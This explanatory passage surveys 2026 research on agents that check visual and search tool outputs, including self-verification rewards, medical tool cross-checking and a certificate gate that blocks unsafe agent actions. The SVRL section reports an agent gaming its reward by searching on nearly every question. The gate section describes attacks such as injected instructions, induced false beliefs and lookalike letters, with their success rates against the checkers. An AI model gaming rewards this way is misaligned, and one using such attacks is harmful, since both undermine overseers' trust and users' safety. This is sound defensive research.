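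*OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also describes an agent trained not to rely on its first look, but leaves the final reading to the model. The agent answers questions about images by searching the web. It has tools to crop an image, sharpen it, straighten a skewed page or increase the resolution, and these tools return only the edited image. For a tenth of the questions selected for training, the researchers blurred, shrank or distorted the image and paired it with the matching repair tool, so that the agent would learn to repair a poor image before searching.

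A super-resolution tool can make an image sharper but less accurate, because it estimates missing pixels from patterns it learned in other images. It may turn a blurred 3 into a crisp 8, for example. The agent keeps every earlier image in its context, so it can compare the repaired version with the original. Removing the repair examples lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks only from 64.6% to 63.3%, perhaps because most of the test images were already clear.

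An instruction to distrust tools can make a model reject true reports, which is the opposite of the override rule's weakness. A fixed preference for or against tools can't separate good outputs from bad ones, so some developers train the model to tell them apart.

### Training a model to grade its search results

In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to grade each tool output before using it. The outputs are web search results rather than captions or detections. In one example, the agent has to identify a bird in a photograph and then find its incubation period.

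The researchers first tested MMSearch-R1, an earlier search agent, on 2,000 questions. Nearly 45% of the results it retrieved were irrelevant. Even when it searched for the right thing and the results contained relevant evidence, its answer was wrong in over 28% of cases, so better searches alone would not have corrected those errors.

Their method, SVRL, has the agent mark every search result with a 1 if it is useful and a 0 if it is not, along with a short explanation. During training, GPT-5 marks the same results. It also receives the right answer, which helps it recognise supporting evidence. The reward combines the agent's answer with its search behaviour:

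reward = 0.9 × correct answer × need for search × number of queries × query marks × result marks + 0.1 × format

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The "need for search" factor drops to 0.1 if the agent searches on a question the original model could answer without tools. The next factor rewards the agent for proposing five different queries, and the last two measure how well its marks agree with GPT-5's.

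Suppose the agent answers correctly with perfect formatting, and every factor is 1 except the result marks, which score 0.6. The reward is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64. If the marks were perfect but the search was unnecessary, the reward would be 0.19. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, however good the marks are. Sathish and colleagues multiplied the factors because adding them made it easier for the model to get partial credit for wrong answers.

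The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 questions. The table compares versions of the method on FVQA and InfoSeek, two sets of image questions that often require outside facts to answer.

| Version | FVQA accuracy | FVQA questions with a search | InfoSeek accuracy | InfoSeek questions with a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch-R1 with a better prompt | 56.4% | 80.3% | 55.1% | 59.7% |
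| Reward for query marks, no penalty for needless searches | 57.7% | 97.6% | 58.2% | 98.0% |
| Penalty for needless searches | 59.9% | 80.3% | 57.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5 filters queries and results during the test | 60.6% | 80.3% | 58.3% | 85.2% |
| Self-verification | 64.2% | 61.2% | 64.1% | 59.2% |

The second row shows how a model can exploit a reward for checking. The agent searched on almost every question because each search gave it another chance to earn credit for its query marks. The penalty for needless searches removed that incentive.

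Self-verification did better than an external GPT-5 filter, and it needs no second model after training. But the last row combines the query and result marks with the other rewards, and no version leaves out only the result marks, so the contribution of grading the results is unknown.

More detailed figures suggest that it is modest. When the query was good and at least one result was useful, the agent with the better prompt still answered wrongly in 33.8% of cases, compared with 29.1% after SVRL training. The final model scored 65.3% on FVQA, a gain of 8.9 points, but it also answered more questions without searching, and accuracy was much higher on those questions. If accuracy with and without a search had stayed the same, this shift alone would account for about 5 of the 8.9 points. This estimate is rough because the questions in each group also changed.

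The gains carried over to three other benchmarks, ranging from 0.9 to 9.4 points. A version built on Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same as the main model on FVQA and InfoSeek.

The agent learns to recognise evidence that supports an answer, which is easier with a web page than with a detection. A page about the wrong bird often names that bird. But if a detector draws a box around a bush and labels it "statue", the label matches what the agent was looking for, and the agent can find the mistake only by looking at the pixels. Human annotations of the objects in each image could be used to mark detections as right or wrong in training data for visual tools, but SVRL has not been tested on such tools.

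### Comparing a classifier, a segmenter and a detector

An agent with several visual tools can compare their outputs. In *MEDVISTAGYM*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a training environment where agents use 15 tools to answer questions about medical images. The tools include a classifier that labels the whole image, segmenters that outline structures and a detector that draws boxes.

In one example, the agent is asked whether the folds of the brain's surface are abnormal. It uses all three kinds of tool, finds that their results agree and correctly answers that the folds are not affected. Such agreement is informative only if the tools tend to make different mistakes.

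In another example, the agent rejects two tool outputs because neither shows the right kind of structure. The question concerns peroxisomes, tiny structures inside cells, but the segmenter outlines cell nuclei and the detector boxes whole cells. The agent examines the image directly and finds that a stain for peroxisome membranes is present in normal cells and missing from altered ones. It combines this with prior knowledge of the altered gene to reach the right answer.

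An agent can notice such a mismatch without knowing the correct outline, because a nucleus is far too large to be a peroxisome. A plausible outline around the wrong peroxisome would be much harder to reject. Lu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how often the agent rejects wrong outputs or how often it rejects correct ones.

The table shows the accuracy of InternVL3-8B, an open vision-language model, on six medical benchmarks. The training examples came from the same collections as the first three benchmarks.

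| Benchmark | Original model, no tools | Original model with tools | Reinforcement learning without tools | Full training with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 43.1% | 28.5% | 35.0% | 81.4% |
| VQA-RAD | 72.9% | 31.7% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PathVQA | 68.1% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| PMC-VQA | 56.5% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| MMMU (health and medicine) | 55.9% | 48.6% | 45.3% | 56.4% |
| MicroVQA | 31.5% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
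| Average | 54.7% | 38.9% | 52.7% | 63.1% |

Giving the untrained model tools lowered its average by almost 16 points. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which describes the medical image alone as "NOT reliable enough" and requires a tool call before any answer. The untrained model also made many errors in using the tools, with only 24.2% of its tool use both correctly formatted and otherwise valid, compared with 99.0% after training. Much of the 24-point difference between the trained and untrained models with tools may come from learning to call the tools properly rather than learning to doubt their outputs.

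The model gains 8.4 points over the original model without tools. About three quarters of the gain comes from SLAKE, and most of the rest comes from MicroVQA, where the model trained without tools did just as well. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by about two points or less. Tools clearly help this model on SLAKE, but these results do not show that it can generally compare or reject them.

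The trained agent also did better with more tools. On VQA-RAD and SLAKE, it averaged 67.3–70.2% with one tool, 71.2–72.9% with two, and 75.3% with five. Each added tool may have supplied information the others lacked, so the rise does not show that the agent was cross-checking them.

The training did include examples meant to teach scepticism about tool outputs. GPT-5 wrote these example runs using the real tools, and was told to acknowledge outputs that had failed or were irrelevant. In a separate check, GPT-5 flagged examples that ignored a tool failure. The later reinforcement learning was less specific and, like DeepEyes's training, gave a bonus to any run that called a tool and ended in the right answer.

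Correct tool outputs also did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In one failure, three tools enhanced the image and located a broken wrist, but the agent diagnosed a Jones fracture, which is a foot injury, instead of a Smith fracture.

### Requiring certificates before an action

A wrong answer about an image can often be corrected later, while a wrong payment may be impossible to reverse. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, therefore propose that a model's own claims should never be enough to authorise an action. In their system, the agent can suggest a click, an email or a transfer, but a separate program decides whether it goes ahead:

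1. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. A fixed list sets out the claims that must be true for that type of action. For a click, the button must exist at the chosen position, match the task and come from a safe source. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the text must reflect what the user wanted and any attachment must be permitted.
3. Separate programs check the claims and issue certificates. They use the page's underlying code, OCR of the screen and the accessibility tree, which is a structured description of the page that screen readers use.
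4. A gate made of ordinary code allows the action only if every claim has an acceptable certificate. If evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible, the gate asks before going ahead. If evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing, it blocks the action.

Each certificate records a claim's type, value, screen position and source, along with the program that checked it, the confidence, the time and a trust label. OCR might read "Pay Vendor A" with a confidence of 0.93, but the certificate would still label the words untrusted because they came from the screen rather than the user, so even a perfect reading of a fraudulent invoice would not authorise a payment.

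The gate can still let a false claim through in three ways. The list may omit a necessary claim, the software may have a flaw, or a checking program may certify something false. Zhang and colleagues bound the combined risk by adding the three:

P(false claim leads to approval) ≤ P(list incomplete) + P(software bypassed) + sum of P(false certificate) over the unsupported claims

With illustrative probabilities of 1%, 0.1%, and 2% for each of three unsupported claims, the limit is 1% + 0.1% + (3 × 2%) = 7.1%. The formula shows where the remaining risk lies, and developers can measure each part, but it does not make the agent safe.

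In an end-to-end test with 200 artificial tasks, none of the 140 unsafe actions passed the gate, and all 60 legitimate tasks succeeded. The true rate at which unsafe actions pass could still be as high as 2.67%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Half of the unsafe tasks contained malicious instructions, and the other half led the agent to believe something false that seemed to justify the action. When the gate used only one source of evidence instead of all three, 40% of these false-belief attacks succeeded.

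A second test ran 120 tasks in a real browser. The gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions, but only 30 of the 35 legitimate tasks (85.7%) succeeded.

Safety instructions were much weaker than the gate. In recorded runs of GPT-5.4, a prompt telling the model to act safely let through 58.2% of unsafe actions, and 85.7% of those caused by a false belief rather than a malicious instruction. When the model could issue its own certificates, every unsafe action passed. The gate let none through in the same recordings, but the researchers assumed its certificates were correct, so this result tests only the gate's logic.

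Before the researchers strengthened the checking programs, 15% of 1,500 attacks got past them. One type of attack replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. After four fixes, none of 1,700 attacks succeeded, but when the researchers removed the fix for lookalike letters on rendered images, all attacks of that kind succeeded again. In another test, 428 of 600 attacks got past one version of the checker by removing or renaming the data fields it relied on.

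The gate adds little delay, since it usually decides in about 2.4 microseconds and gathering all the evidence takes less than 0.2 seconds. Preparing the lists takes human work. When GPT-5.4 drafted them for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the 50 conditions that experts considered necessary. Automated attacks and an expert review raised this to 100%, with less than a minute of expert time per tool.

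A certificate records that a program supports a claim, but the claim may still be false. If OCR misreads 831K as 83K on a photographed receipt, it can certify the wrong amount. On a web page, the code contains the exact characters and can expose the mistake, but a photograph has no such second source. The design includes certificates for objects and their positions, but the tests relied on page code, OCR and accessibility trees, so they don't show how well the gate would handle a detector that mistakes a bush for a statue.

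*LEDGERMIND* (2026) applies a related idea to answers instead of actions. It keeps a structured record of tool outputs and uses it to target unsupported reasoning, including cases where an agent cites evidence that does not support its claim. Such a record can expose an agent that misreports its tools, but not one that accurately repeats a false detection, because its answer would still agree with the record.

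### When a check pays

Like a crop check, all these methods can reject correct outputs. Whether they improve accuracy depends on four quantities: the tool's error rate *e*, the share *a* of wrong outputs that the agent would otherwise accept, the share *c* of those that the check catches, and the share *f* of correct outputs that it wrongly rejects. For *N* outputs:

errors prevented = *N* × *e* × *a* × *c*

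correct outputs lost = *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*

If each prevented error saves one answer and each lost output spoils one, the check helps when prevented errors outnumber lost outputs. The table shows the same check applied to two batches of 1,000 OCR readings. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Worn receipts | Clean invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 300 | 20 |
| Wrong readings the agent would accept (80%) | 240 | 16 |
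| Errors the check prevents (50% of those) | 120 | 8 |
| Correct readings | 700 | 980 |
| Correct readings the check rejects (4%) | 28 | 39 |
| Net effect on right answers | +92 | −31 |

The check helps on the worn receipts and hurts on the clean invoices, although it works equally well on both. It helps only when the tool's error rate is above *f* ÷ (*ac* + *f*), which here is 0.04 ÷ 0.44, or about 9%. If a check mostly repeats the tool's own mistakes, as when an agent sends the same query to the same detector again, *c* is close to zero and even a very small *f* makes the check do more harm than good.

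SVRL reports counts for a filter of this kind. GPT-5 labeled 2,557 of 5,490 search results as noise and the other 2,933 as useful. The trained agent rejected 1,062 of the noisy results (42%) and only 82 of the useful ones (2.8%), so it removed about 13 noisy results for every useful one it lost. Noise was so common that the agent could miss more than half of it and still remove many noisy results. These counts don't measure the effect on answers, since losing one of several useful pages may do no harm, while losing the only one could make the question unanswerable.

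An agent can avoid many of these losses by checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the OCR example, it would check the worn receipts but not the clean invoices. In a related approach, *Proof-of-Perception* (Fayyazi and Akrami, 2026) makes extra tool calls only when they are needed and otherwise stops early. Selective checking depends on a good signal of when a check is needed. The model's own confidence is a poor signal because it often stays high when the model is given false text.

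A rejection also does less harm if the agent then tries again. If the agent recovered the right value for 30 of the 39 clean readings that the check rejected, it would lose only 9, almost the same as the 8 errors the check prevented.

The calculation changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose that one in 1,000 actions proposed by a browser agent is unsafe, and that the certificate gate stops it but also blocks 5 in 35 legitimate tasks, as it did in the browser test. The gate would then block about 143 legitimate tasks to prevent one unsafe action. That would not be worthwhile if the worst outcome were a click on the wrong link, but it would be if the unsafe action would empty a bank account and a person could approve each blocked task in a few seconds.
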